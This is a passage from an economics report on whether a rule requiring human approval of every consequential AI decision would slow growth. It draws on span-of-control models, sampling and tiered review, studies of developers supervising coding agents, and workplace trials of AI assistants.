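The verifiable share is the fraction of tasks in the safe industrial zone. As computing power grows, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI in the runaway risk zone as well, because a firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm. An enforced approval requirement would leave those tasks to people or leave them undone, which would add to the forgone output.

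### Why human checking might erode

Catalini and colleagues think that today's arrangement, with a human in the loop, undermines itself. People become good checkers by doing routine work, and AI is taking over the routine work. In the model, experience settles at

(routine work + simulated practice) / d

where d is the rate at which experience fades. If AI halves the hours of routine work and nobody adds simulated practice, experience eventually halves too, and verification becomes twice as expensive. They cite an estimate by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by 16 percent relative to other workers.

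They also describe a "codifier's curse", in which each correction an expert makes to an AI system becomes training data that helps AI replace the expert. Having AI check AI would be cheaper, but the two systems may miss the same errors.

The formulas imply that cheap computing eventually makes every task cheap to automate, and that the verifiable share shrinks if checkers lose experience while wages, budgets and feedback times stay the same. But Catalini and colleagues take wages, budgets and the growth of computing as given, and assume that AI crowds out routine practice. The codifier's curse is outside the core model, and nobody has measured the penalty for letting AI check AI. Catalini and colleagues accept that simulated practice and better monitoring tools could offset checkers' loss of experience, but have no estimates of which effect would be larger.

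Taken literally, however, an extension of the model implies that losing experience would make verification cheaper. The extension assumes that experts' pay rises faster than their expertise, so experienced checkers cost more per task.

The equations also do not support Catalini and colleagues' claim that checking capacity strictly caps the value an economy can produce. In their production function, human oversight and verified AI labour have an elasticity of substitution of one, so output can grow without limit as agents multiply, as long as the verifiable share stays above zero. That share also counts kinds of task rather than numbers of actions, so in the model a firm that can afford to check one contract can check a billion without using more human time. They argue separately that checkers could not keep up with so many agents, but they leave this limit, the one that matters most for a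 tool AI economy, out of the core model.

It is also uncertain whether reviewers have to learn by doing the work. *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI could let people judge work they cannot do themselves. Its example is the record producer Rick Rubin, who says he has no technical ability and artists pay him for his confidence in his own taste. That may work for music, but someone who had never worked on a drug trial would struggle to spot a badly designed one.

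### Where firms would keep people anyway

An approval requirement costs little where firms would choose to involve a person without it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, give a reason to expect many such cases. They model work as a series of improvements that ends when the worker fails to spot another one. If the worker spots the next improvement with probability γ and each is worth M, the whole series is worth

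γM / (1 − γ)

Agrawal and colleagues use γ for a worker's skill at what they call opportunity judgement, and find that better tools always make this skill more valuable. A worker with a γ of 0.9 produces 9M, and one with a γ of 0.95 produces 19M, so a tool that doubles M adds about twice as much to the second worker's output.

Payoff judgement is knowing what to do once the situation is clear, as when a doctor chooses a treatment after a diagnosis. Better tools usually make this judgement more valuable too, but not always, because people with good tools put in less effort. If their effort drops far enough, the work may succeed less often.

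Full automation requires someone to specify both kinds of judgement in advance, which makes the system less flexible. If a machine is only 90 percent as likely as the first worker to spot each improvement, γ falls from 0.9 to 0.81 and the series is worth 4.3M instead of 9M. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better tools could make full automation less attractive, because people can do more with them. But this result assumes that the automated system doesn't improve while the tools do. The same advances in AI would probably improve both, and Catalini and colleagues expect machines to keep acquiring the judgement that people now supply.

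Keeping people can also save money. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, find that firms often save most by letting AI do part of a task and leaving the rest to workers, because good accuracy is fairly cheap but near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more. For computer vision tasks, they estimate that individual firms could profitably automate work accounting for about 11 percent of labour costs, most of it only partly. The share rises sharply if one AI service can spread its development costs across the whole economy.

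These workers handle what the machine can't do well enough, and nobody needs to approve the rest. So the result is better evidence that people will keep handling exceptions than that they will keep approving every action.

### Whether human effort grows with the work

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that twice as much AI-assisted work takes about twice as much human effort, unless AI can do the job entirely alone. In the model,

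human effort = (ν + c) × E

where E is the number of decisions in a job and ν is the fraction for which AI can't predict what the person wants. The term c is the effort per decision of checking, correcting and dividing up the work. Liang acknowledges that the proportional relationship is built into the assumptions.

Even if humans must approve every decision, that requirement does not cap growth by itself. In one of Liang's simulations, human effort per decision falls from 1.05 to 0.06 as the share of a person's wants that AI correctly infers rises from zero to 99 percent. The same person could then direct about 17 times as much work. Output stops growing only when effort per decision stops falling. In the simulation, that happens at 0.05 because Liang fixed the effort needed for checking at that level.

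Liang also calculates how often a person must check a long job to keep the chance of an error-free run between checks at 80 percent or higher. An AI that gets 95 percent of steps right needs a check every 4 steps. At 99 percent it needs one every 22 steps, and at 99.9 percent every 223. Liang describes this as slow progress because each extra nine of reliability takes about as much engineering effort as the one before. But each extra nine also cuts the remaining human checks by about nine tenths.

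Demirer and colleagues show how much time firms can save by checking only the end of a chain of AI steps. The expected human time is the time needed to check the last step, divided by the probability that the whole chain succeeds. In one of their examples, the quickest way to handle three steps separately is for a person to do two of them and check the AI's work on the third, which takes 35.4 units of time. If AI does all three and the person checks only the final result, the expected time is 15.6 units, even though the chain succeeds only about a quarter of the time and the person has to check nearly four attempts on average. A rule that required a check after every AI step would more than double the human time in this example.

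The calculation assumes that the final check catches any earlier mistake and that a failed attempt wastes only the checker's time. Both assumptions suit a draft report or a computer simulation, but not a chain that changes a patient's dose, because nobody can delete the result and try again. Chains therefore save the most time in the work leading up to a consequential action, and that work needs no approval anyway.

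### Plans, tiers and samples

Suppose a firm's AI takes a million actions a year, a proper review takes ten minutes, and each reviewer works 1,600 hours a year. The table uses invented but plausible numbers to compare approving every action with four methods that need less reviewer time.

| Method | What people review | Hours a year | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | A million actions, ten minutes each | 167,000 | 104 |
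| Plans | 1,000 plans, 20 hours each | 20,000 | 12.5 |
| Tiers | The top 1,000 actions for ten hours each, the next 50,000 for ten minutes | 18,300 | 11.5 |
| Automatic checks | The rules that a computer applies to every action | 2,000 | 1.3 |
| Samples | 300 actions from each month's batch | 600 | 0.4 |

Each plan that people approve here covers 1,000 actions. Approving a plan still counts as human approval of every consequential decision if the plan lists them all and the AI stops whenever it needs to depart from it, but not if the AI makes a consequential choice that the plan left open. Liang gives the example of asking AI to spend $10,000 on building an app that earns $100,000 a year. The AI might propose an app that is legally doubtful or likely to collapse after six months, which the request didn't rule out. People often discover such objections only when they see a proposal, so even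 a careful plan will leave some of their preferences out.

With tiers, reviewers spend ten hours on each of the most important actions, compared with ten minutes if every action got equal time. Nobody sees the other 949,000 actions, so the method fits the definition of tool AI only if those really are inconsequential. Small actions can also add up, as when a million minor price changes move a whole market. If AI sorts the actions, it controls which decisions reach a person, so humans are no longer in every loop.

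Firms might also choose the wrong tiers. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to pay for careful checking where they are liable for failures but to spend little where the harm is spread thinly over many people. The law would probably have to set the tiers to protect the public.

When reviewers check a random sample, they need hardly any more effort as output grows. If 300 randomly chosen actions contain no errors, a reviewer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the batch are wrong, whether the batch contains ten thousand actions or ten million. This assumes that reviewers recognise the errors in the sample, which they often fail to do.

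But a 1 percent error rate would still mean 10,000 bad actions in every million. To show with the same confidence that errors are rarer than one in a million, reviewers would have to check about three million actions. Sampling therefore suits small, reversible mistakes better than rare disasters. It also gives up individual approval, because most actions take effect without anyone reviewing them. A firm could hold back each batch until its sample passes, but the reviewer would then be approving the AI's average performance rather than each decision.

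### Decisions that are cheap and expensive to check

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how little human time automatic checking can require. Alpöge released it on November 20, 2026 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 30 working years to read it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, but this takes no longer for a long proof than for a short one.

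Software and engineering can use the same approach to the extent that people can write down exactly what they want, which is often difficult. Catalini and colleagues point out that a program can pass all its functional tests and still contain a hidden security flaw.

An automatic check no longer counts as human approval when passing it triggers a consequential action. A finished proof triggers nothing, so the proof checker Lean can replace a human reader. If a software update installed itself on a power grid after passing its tests, people would have approved the tests but not the update.

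A long-term policy choice is much harder to check. Suppose an AI recommends that a government raise the pension age over the next 20 years. No test can show today whether that is right. The results will take decades to appear, changes in health and employment will obscure them, and citizens will disagree about what counts as success. Catalini and colleagues include economic policy among the decisions that are too expensive to verify.

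A parliament can authorise a pension reform without verifying its results, as parliaments always have. If experts spent 50,000 hours reviewing the proposal at $100 an hour, the review would cost $5 million, a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of dollars a large country spends on pensions each year. Such decisions are expensive to approve, but there are too few of them to slow growth much.

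Approval is more likely to limit growth where decisions are numerous, individually important and slow to show their results, as in medical treatment, lending to new businesses and hiring. A plan approved in advance can't anticipate every patient, reviewing only a sample leaves most patients without a reviewer, and no computer can yet prove that a treatment was the right choice. If people must approve each decision, the number of treatments, loans and hires can grow only as fast as the number of reviewers and the speed at which they work.

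## How many AI systems one person can direct

A doctor who has to approve every treatment can oversee far fewer AI systems than one who sees only the cases AI can't handle. The number of workers or AI systems one person can direct is called the span of control. Economists modeled it long before modern AI, and their model shows why better AI might not increase the span when a person has to approve every decision.

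### Experts who see only the exceptions

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, asked how a firm should organise its knowledge when it is hard to find out who can solve a given problem. His answer was a hierarchy in which workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to specialists, so only a few people have to learn the rare ones. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, explain that this also saves the experts' time, since their working hours limit how much they can reuse their knowledge.

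The span of control follows from her working day. Suppose that each worker attempts one problem a day and solves a share z of them. The worker passes on the remaining 1 − z, and each request for help takes up a fraction h of the expert's day, whether or not she knows the answer. With n workers, her day is full when

h × n × (1 − z) = 1, so n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models experts who help workers with the problems they can't solve. Suppose each worker faces one problem a day and solves 95 percent of them alone, and helping with one takes the expert a tenth of a day. One expert can then direct 200 workers, who bring her ten problems a day. AI systems could fill the workers' role.

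### A rule that a person must review everything

None of these papers models a law that requires a person to review every case, but the calculation extends to such a law. If each review takes as long as helping did, the expert spends h on every job, including the ones that AI got right. Her day is full when h × n = 1, so the span is 1/h. The table compares the two arrangements for h = 0.1.

| Share of jobs that AI completes alone (z) | Span if the expert sees only exceptions | Span if she reviews every job |
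|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 80% | 50 | 10 |
| 95% | 200 | 10 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 10 |

Better AI widens the first span without limit but barely changes the second. The second span stays slightly below ten until AI is perfect, because rejected work needs another review. If 95 percent of attempts pass, the average job needs 1.05 reviews and the span is 9.5. Only faster reviews can raise it above ten. Halving h would double both spans.

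Both columns assume that an AI system takes a day to do each job, as a worker would. If it took a tenth of a day, the expert could direct only 20 systems by exception (at a z of 95 percent) or one under universal review, but she would still get through the same 200 or ten jobs a day. The number of jobs per day is therefore a better measure of approval capacity than the number of AI systems she can direct, which can fall because the systems got faster.

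Large organisations usually overcome the limits of one manager by adding layers of management, and this works well for handling exceptions. If a middle layer of specialist AI systems solved nine tenths of the problems that the first layer passed on, the expert would see only one job in 200, and the number of AI systems she could direct would rise from 200 to 2,000.

Adding layers of management doesn't increase the number of AI systems per person when a person must review every job. A manager with ten reviewers, each of whom directs ten AI systems, is nominally in charge of 100 systems, but that takes 11 people, or about nine systems per person. With another layer, 111 people direct 1,000 systems, which is still about nine each. If the managers also had to check every decision, each job would need two reviews and the number of systems per person would fall to five. AI could do the reviewing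 in the middle layers, but then a person would no longer approve each decision.

### AI that can advise but not work

Ide and Talamàs use the hierarchy model to compare two kinds of AI. In their model, people differ in the share of problems they can solve. Attempting a problem takes one unit of a person's time, and a solved problem yields one unit of output. People work alone or in firms with at most two layers, made up of workers and the "solvers" who help them. One unit of computing power runs one AI agent, and all agents are equally knowledgeable.

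In Ide and Talamàs's model, autonomous AI can be a worker or a solver, and it can produce without any human involvement. Non-autonomous AI can only advise human workers who get stuck. They assume that computing power is abundant, so there are more AI agents than people have time to work with.

AI agents that are not autonomous can work only on problems that people bring them, and people run out of time to attempt problems long before the computing power runs out. Some computing power therefore lies idle, and the price of renting it falls to zero. Output is strictly lower than with autonomous AI, because an economy with autonomous AI could copy every firm in the restricted economy and also have the idle agents work by themselves.

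The table covers one of the cases Ide and Talamàs plot. In this case, people's knowledge is spread evenly from those who can solve nothing to those who can solve everything, h is 0.5, and AI solves 85 percent of problems. The wages and output follow from their equations and an added assumption of ten AI agents per person.

| | No AI | Non-autonomous AI | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
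| Wage of the most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |
| Output per person | 0.69 | 0.87 | More than 9 |

The least knowledgeable people gain most from a restriction that keeps AI from working autonomously. Someone who can't solve any problems alone succeeds 85 percent of the time with AI advice, and because the advice is free, she keeps everything she produces. If AI is autonomous, an agent could earn 0.85 by working alone, so firms have to pay that much to rent it as an adviser. Each agent can advise two such workers, who split its rent and each keep about 0.43.

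The order is reversed for the most knowledgeable person, who can direct about 13 AI workers and earns 2.00 with autonomous AI. Under the restriction, she loses those workers and has to compete with free advice, which in this example leaves her worse off than if AI did not exist.

The tenfold gap in output depends on the assumption of ten agents per person. If a person has to attempt every problem, output can never exceed one unit per person, however much computing power there is. With autonomous AI, each additional agent adds 0.85 units. The restricted economy therefore has a ceiling on its level of output that the autonomous economy lacks, at least while there are enough problems to work on. Ide and Talamàs leave the size of the output loss to future research.

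They also limit firms to two layers, so a worker who asks AI for help can't then ask a person. They report that the least knowledgeable people would still prefer non-autonomous AI if firms could have more layers. The model is also static, which is a more serious limitation for questions about growth. Computing power and the knowledge of both people and AI are fixed, and nobody invests or does research. The model can therefore show that the restriction lowers output at a given moment, but not whether it slows growth.

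The model probably overstates how much an approval requirement would reduce output, for two reasons. It assumes that AI advice helps people solve more problems but never saves them time, whereas a tool that let them attempt twice as many problems a day would double the ceiling. It also assumes that AI can't do the work even if a person approves the result, which is a stricter limit than tool AI requires. Under an approval requirement, AI could draft a whole contract for a lawyer to check. If checking took half as long as doing the job, and everyone were able to check, output would be about 1.7 per person, roughly twice the figure in the table. If checking took a tenth as long (h = 0.1), output would be about 8.5 per person.

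### AI with different strengths from people

In this model, the more knowledgeable of two solvers can solve everything that the other can. Real AI systems are better than people at some things and worse at others. Ide and Talamàs (2026), in *The Turing Valley*, study a version in which each problem requires two kinds of knowledge. AI has more of one and people have more of the other. Nobody can tell who will solve a problem until someone tries, so AI attempts each one first and passes on its failures. Handling a failure takes a person as long as a fresh attempt, so the span of control is

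n = 1 / (1 − F)

where F is the share of problems that AI solves. This is the earlier formula with an h of 1, and at 95 percent it gives a span of 20.

Suppose that, out of 100 problems, both people and AI can solve 20, only people can solve another 20, only AI can solve 40, and neither can solve the last 20. A person working alone solves 40 percent of what she attempts. If AI goes first, it solves 60 and leaves her 40, and she solves half of those. AI makes her time more productive by removing many problems she would have failed to solve. If she attempted all 100, she would add the same 20 solutions to AI's 60, but it would take her two and a half times as long.

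Now suppose AI learns to solve ten more problems. Her span rises from 2.5 to 3.3 whichever ten they are, but her time can become more or less valuable, depending on how many of the ten she could already solve. If eight of the ten were problems nobody could solve before, she succeeds with 18 of the remaining 30, or 60 percent, and her wage goes up. If seven of the ten were problems she used to solve, she succeeds with only 13 of the 30, or 43 percent, and her wage goes down.

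Wages also depend on whether people can build on AI's partial solutions. If people can always combine their knowledge with AI's, improving AI where it is weak only removes problems that they were helping to solve, and wages fall. Improving AI where it is already strong raises wages whether or not people can build on its partial solutions.

All this depends on AI recognising its own failures. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that AI sometimes gives wrong answers that look right, and that only someone who knows the subject can spot them. It finds that as AI improves, the number of junior workers per expert first falls and then rises. If AI does the juniors' routine work, for example, a firm at first needs fewer juniors but about as many experts. Later it hires juniors who know more, who check AI's work and pass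 fewer problems on to the experts. This result concerns workers rather than AI systems, but it is a good reason not to expect better AI to reduce the need for experts straight away.

Errors that the AI does not detect would also limit the span of control, even if no law required human approval. Suppose an expert who handles exceptions also spends a hundredth of a day, or about five minutes, checking each finished job. At an h of 0.1 and a z of 95 percent, her span falls from 200 to 67. Better AI could not raise it above 100 unless she could safely skip or speed up these checks. An approval requirement therefore costs less when AI makes undetected errors, because a careful firm would do more of the checking anyway.

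### How many agents developers supervise

Software developers provide the best current evidence, because many already run several AI agents at once. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* analysed 30 days of activity in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At their busiest, 84 percent of users ran only one or two agents at a time. The data exclude any agents these users ran in other products.

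Experienced users run a few more agents at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 Microsoft developers who regularly use several agents. Most ran two to four at once, most commonly three. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight, although one also described giving small, separate tasks to 20 cloud agents. They started extra agents mainly to fill the time spent waiting for the first, so the numbers partly reflect how long agents take to finish.

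These figures are far below the spans of ten and 200 in the earlier example, but they are counts of agents rather than jobs, and the agents work fast. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Someone who reads every line could therefore keep up with less than a third of the output of one agent writing continuously. Developers who run three agents must either leave much of the code unread or use agents that spend most of their time on tasks other than writing code, such as running tests.

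Interviews suggest that developers skip some checks on their AI agents' work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at one large technology company. Few watched their agents work, and most checked the results afterwards. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly what the code did. Others let agents "run wild" on prototypes that nobody would depend on.

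The interviews also help explain why h is hard to reduce. Developers said they review their own code much faster than code they did not write. When they asked an agent to fix a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed other parts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. In that survey, 59 percent found reviewing code they had not written very or extremely demanding, and 58 percent said the same about keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents. Most still said agents reduced their overall workload.

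When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were about firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects. These features would make it safer for people to review only exceptions. If people had to approve every action, the features would do less to increase the number of agents one person could direct, except where they also made each review quicker. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that such approval would become a formality if agents produced decisions faster than people could check them.

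Better tools can help people coordinate more agents. Long and colleagues built a planning screen and a dashboard that shows which agents need attention, and tested them with 16 developers on 20-minute coding tasks. With the new tools, the average developer ran 3.25 agents at the busiest moment, compared with 2.31 without them, and completed 63 percent more tasks per minute. The developers did not feel significantly more in control of the agents. The trial also did not require them to review or merge any code, so it did not measure h, the review time that would limit how many agents a person could direct under an approval requirement.

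## What trials of AI-assisted workers show

Most trials of AI at work, like the *ParallelPilot* trial, measure how much faster people finish a task with AI's help, but not how long a person needs to approve AI's work. Some still help test the growth argument, because they show what happens to total output when one step of a job speeds up and people still do the rest.

### Trials of AI agents

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, began its latest trial of experienced programmers in August 2025 (METR 2026). The 57 open-source developers worked on more than 800 tasks in their own projects. They described each task in advance, and METR then chose at random whether they could use AI, which increasingly meant coding agents such as Claude Code. The ten developers who had taken part in an earlier trial needed 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits needed 4 percent less.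 Both results could be due to chance. The first is compatible with a range from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more, and the second with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

METR calls the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours instead of 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and the true time saving is probably larger than measured. The blogger TFD (2026) estimates a 6 percent speedup overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*.

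METR's earlier trial, from February to June 2025, found instead that developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports that sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they knew well, mostly using the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that the developers had expected AI to make them 20 to 24 percent faster.

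This misjudgement is a reason for caution about surveys. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent said that AI had made them three times as fast. The same people said it had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR phrased the question. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken weeks by hand but is not worth much. Output statistics measure value, so even honest reports of speed can exaggerate the economic gain.

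Alibaba has tested an arrangement much like one in which humans handle the exceptions. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an August 2024 trial with 647 customer service workers on Alibaba's shopping platform, Taobao. The company gave 302 of them, chosen at random, a large language model agent that answered standard queries while the worker supervised and could take over. The others handled every chat themselves.

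Only 5.8 percent of chats were simple enough for the agent. Those chats became 16.8 percent shorter, and the average chat became 3.2 percent shorter. Workers with an agent also finished their other chats 1.8 percent faster, because they switched between conversations less often. Weighted by the number of chats, this side effect contributed more to the total time saved than the agent's chats did.

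The agent completed 35 percent of its chats alone, in about a third of the time workers took on comparable ones. When it handed a worker a problem it could not solve, the chat lasted 19 percent longer than if a worker had handled it from the start. When it handed over a frustrated customer, the chat lasted 41 percent longer and the customer's rating was nearly one point lower on a five-point scale. These times include the agent's part of the chat, so they do not measure the worker's own effort. But they give reason to question models that assume taking over a failed job is no more work for a person than starting fresh.

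A trial of job interviews comes closer to an approval requirement. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer. More of them started work and stayed, and they were no less productive. The AI's interviews were more consistent and drew out more relevant information, so the recruiters may have had better evidence.

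However, recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Suppose a recruiter spends 30 minutes on an interview and ten reviewing it. If AI does the interview and the review takes 20 minutes, each recruiter can handle twice as many applicants. Adding more AI interviewers could not raise that figure, because the recruiter would already be spending the whole day on reviews. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out that the trial covered one recruitment provider and one family of jobs, so reviews elsewhere may not slow down as much.

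Reviews may be slow partly because people understand work less well when they did not do it themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a small web game. They randomly gave each student either a coding agent or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, both running on GPT-4.1. The students with agents finished faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When they later had to extend the code without an agent, they did only slightly better than the others, and worse once the researchers adjusted for their head start. This is a small study of students, but it suggests that agents can save time on the work while making a sound review take longer.

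### Early trials of assistants

The best-known early trials tested systems that suggest text or code. These are tools in the strict sense because nothing happens until a person accepts a suggestion.

In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with access took about 40 percent less time and wrote better texts. Less skilled writers gained the most, as *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes.

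In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare workers who had it with those still waiting. The assistant used an early GPT model to suggest replies. Workers with access resolved 15 percent more problems an hour. Novices gained far more than that, while the most skilled workers became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

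A team led by Kevin Zheyuan Cui ran three field experiments with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Programmers with access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time completed code as they typed, finished 26 percent more tasks. The less experienced programmers again gained the most.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned more than 2,200 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Teams with an agent made 50 percent more advertisements per worker and wrote better text, but their images were no better and their advertisements were more alike.

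The gains in these trials and in METR's results vary too much to name a typical one. The largest have come on short, self-contained tasks and among inexperienced workers. If decisions required human approval, the reviewers would mostly be experienced people judging consequential decisions, so a 40 percent time saving on writing tasks is probably a poor guide to how much faster they could approve decisions with AI.

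### What happens after the assisted step

Two large studies published in 2026 follow AI-written code beyond the point where most trials stop.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The company counted pull requests, sets of code changes that a developer submits for review. Ten months later, the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21. Because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, the researchers prefer a more cautious estimate of a 46 percent gain, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month.

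The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and AI reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. People left written comments on 21 percent of pull requests, down from 39 percent.

These figures give a rough estimate of how many fewer pull requests the company could have handled under a strict rule. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 after it. People commented on about 39 of the original 100 and 65 of the 310, so the number of commented reviews rose by two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. If the company had required comments on the same share as before, and reviewers had still commented on only 65, it could have handled 1.7 times as many pull requests instead of 3.1 times. If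 it had required only that a person look at the same 89 percent as before, it could have handled 2.4 times as many.

Reviewers might have worked faster if a rule had forced them to, so the true burden could have been smaller. Still, this is some of the best evidence for the third premise, that approval capacity grows slowly. When code became much easier to produce, the amount of detailed human review grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The company avoided a bottleneck by letting AI do much of the reviewing, which an approval requirement would forbid for consequential changes.

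The lighter review did not visibly harm the code. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though this measure misses undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

Human review is also getting rarer in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines more than 2,000 public code repositories from AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For developers who run fleets of agents, the figure was below 30 percent, down from about 50 percent for the same developers before agents existed. Because their work already got less review than others' did, the 20-point fall is a better measure of the effect of agents than the 50-point gap between their pull requests and those with no sign of AI.

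AI can help with reviewing too, but it has not yet removed the backlog. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 percent of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. Those who used it still had trouble with the volume. Overloaded developers may be more likely to adopt AI, so the finding does not show that AI is useless to reviewers.

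Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) follow the same problem through to finished software in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows each measure of output as a multiple of its level before adoption. The last column combines autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

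| Measure of output | Autocomplete only | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rises 180 percent, but releases rise only 30 percent. Some of the extra code may be padding, since agents write long-winded code, and some releases may contain more improvements than others, but neither is likely to explain the whole pattern. The gains also shrink with autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

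Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The model fits the autocomplete data best with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 and a weight of 75 percent on the previous stage's output. With these values, the formula for workers who stay in their current tasks implies that even an unlimited supply from one stage raises the next stage's output by at most 59 percent. The gain shrinks at each later stage, so unlimited code would raise releases, five stages after code-writing, by only about 10 percent.

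Autocomplete has already raised releases by that much. Agents that work alongside developers have raised them by 20 percent, because they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests. The ceiling therefore applied to a tool that only wrote code, and it rose when tools also helped with the tasks that slowed developers down.

This supports the view that human steps limit output, but it does not measure σ for approval, because the human effort in the model also includes planning, testing and deciding when to publish. Demirer, Musolff and Yang call their model highly stylised and the exercise suggestive.

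Producing more software also does not guarantee that more of it gets used. More new applications have appeared in major app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces studied. The new applications may be poor, or customers may take time to find them. If customers' attention is the limit, quicker approval would add little, which would count against the fourth premise in this market.

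### From a saving on one task to GDP

Economists usually turn the results of trials into an economy-wide gain by multiplying three numbers:

productivity gain ≈ share of costs in suitable tasks × share of those tasks where firms use AI × average cost saving

Suppose that AI could help with tasks that make up 20 percent of all costs, that firms use it for a quarter of those tasks, and that it cuts the cost of each by 15 percent. The total saving is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.15, or 0.75 percent. If adoption takes ten years, that adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

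The cost saving has to be measured on finished work. If AI lets programmers make 2.8 times as many commits in the same time, the cost of a commit falls by 64 percent, but if they publish only 1.3 times as many releases, the cost of a release falls by 23 percent. If software is worth 2 percent of GDP and every firm uses AI, the gain would be 1.3 percent using the saving per commit and 0.5 percent using the saving per release.

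Approval costs reduce the saving too. If AI does a $100 task for $10, the saving is 90 percent, but if a person must then spend $30 worth of time approving the result, the saving falls to 60 percent. If AI did 5 percent of the economy's work, the overall gain would fall from 4.5 to 3 percent.

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in a 2024 paper, which put the gain in American productivity from AI at 0.71 percent over ten years. He expects AI to affect only about 5 percent of output in that time, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Together, these figures imply a cost saving of about 14 percent on the affected output. Acemoglu based the saving on early trials of writing and customer support, and thought AI would do less well at hard tasks, such as diagnosing a cough, where success is difficult to measure.

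Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same method in 2024, and their median estimate was that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points to productivity growth every year. Over a decade, that is roughly ten times the gain Acemoglu forecast. The difference comes entirely from their more optimistic reading of the evidence on exposure, adoption and savings.

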